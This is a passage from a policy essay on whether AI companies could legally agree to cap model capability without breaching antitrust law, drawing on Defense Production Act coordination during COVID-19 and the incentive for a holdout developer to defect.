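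The accusation that leading companies want a slowdown to protect themselves from competition is less convincing when the limit is on capability. Such a limit would stop leaders like Anthropic or OpenAI first, while rivals could keep advancing until they reached the same point. An agreement that limited every company's *rate* of improvement would be more suspect, because it would preserve their current ranking. Safety requirements that only the largest companies could afford would also be more suspect.

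A narrow agreement could reduce both dangers. It would restrict the training or use of models above a published limit, and leave prices, customers and existing products alone. Any developer could join on the same terms. Officials would attend the meetings, and the agreement would expire unless they renewed it. Congress has permitted similar coordination before. In 2020, under the Defense Production Act, medical suppliers coordinated their response to COVID-19 with protection from antitrust suits. Federal officials chaired their meetings, and competition authorities monitored them.

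Such an agreement would be voluntary, but its legality and much of its credibility would depend on the government. It is a smaller intervention than licensing because officials would not need to judge every model. They would still gain influence over the companies, and the administration that blacklisted Anthropic might use it. Publishing the terms and meeting minutes would make that harder.

Even a legal agreement would not cover companies that refused to sign. If four of five equally matched developers slowed down and the fifth gained a six-month lead, the fifth's chance of winning the commercial prize would rise from 20 to 28 percent, using Gan's figure for how much an early arrival matters. The four could decide that the extra safety is worth the lost ground, but each would also know that it could gain the lead itself by refusing to slow down. American law lets the companies jointly ask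 Congress for a limit that binds all five, and they need no exemption to do so.
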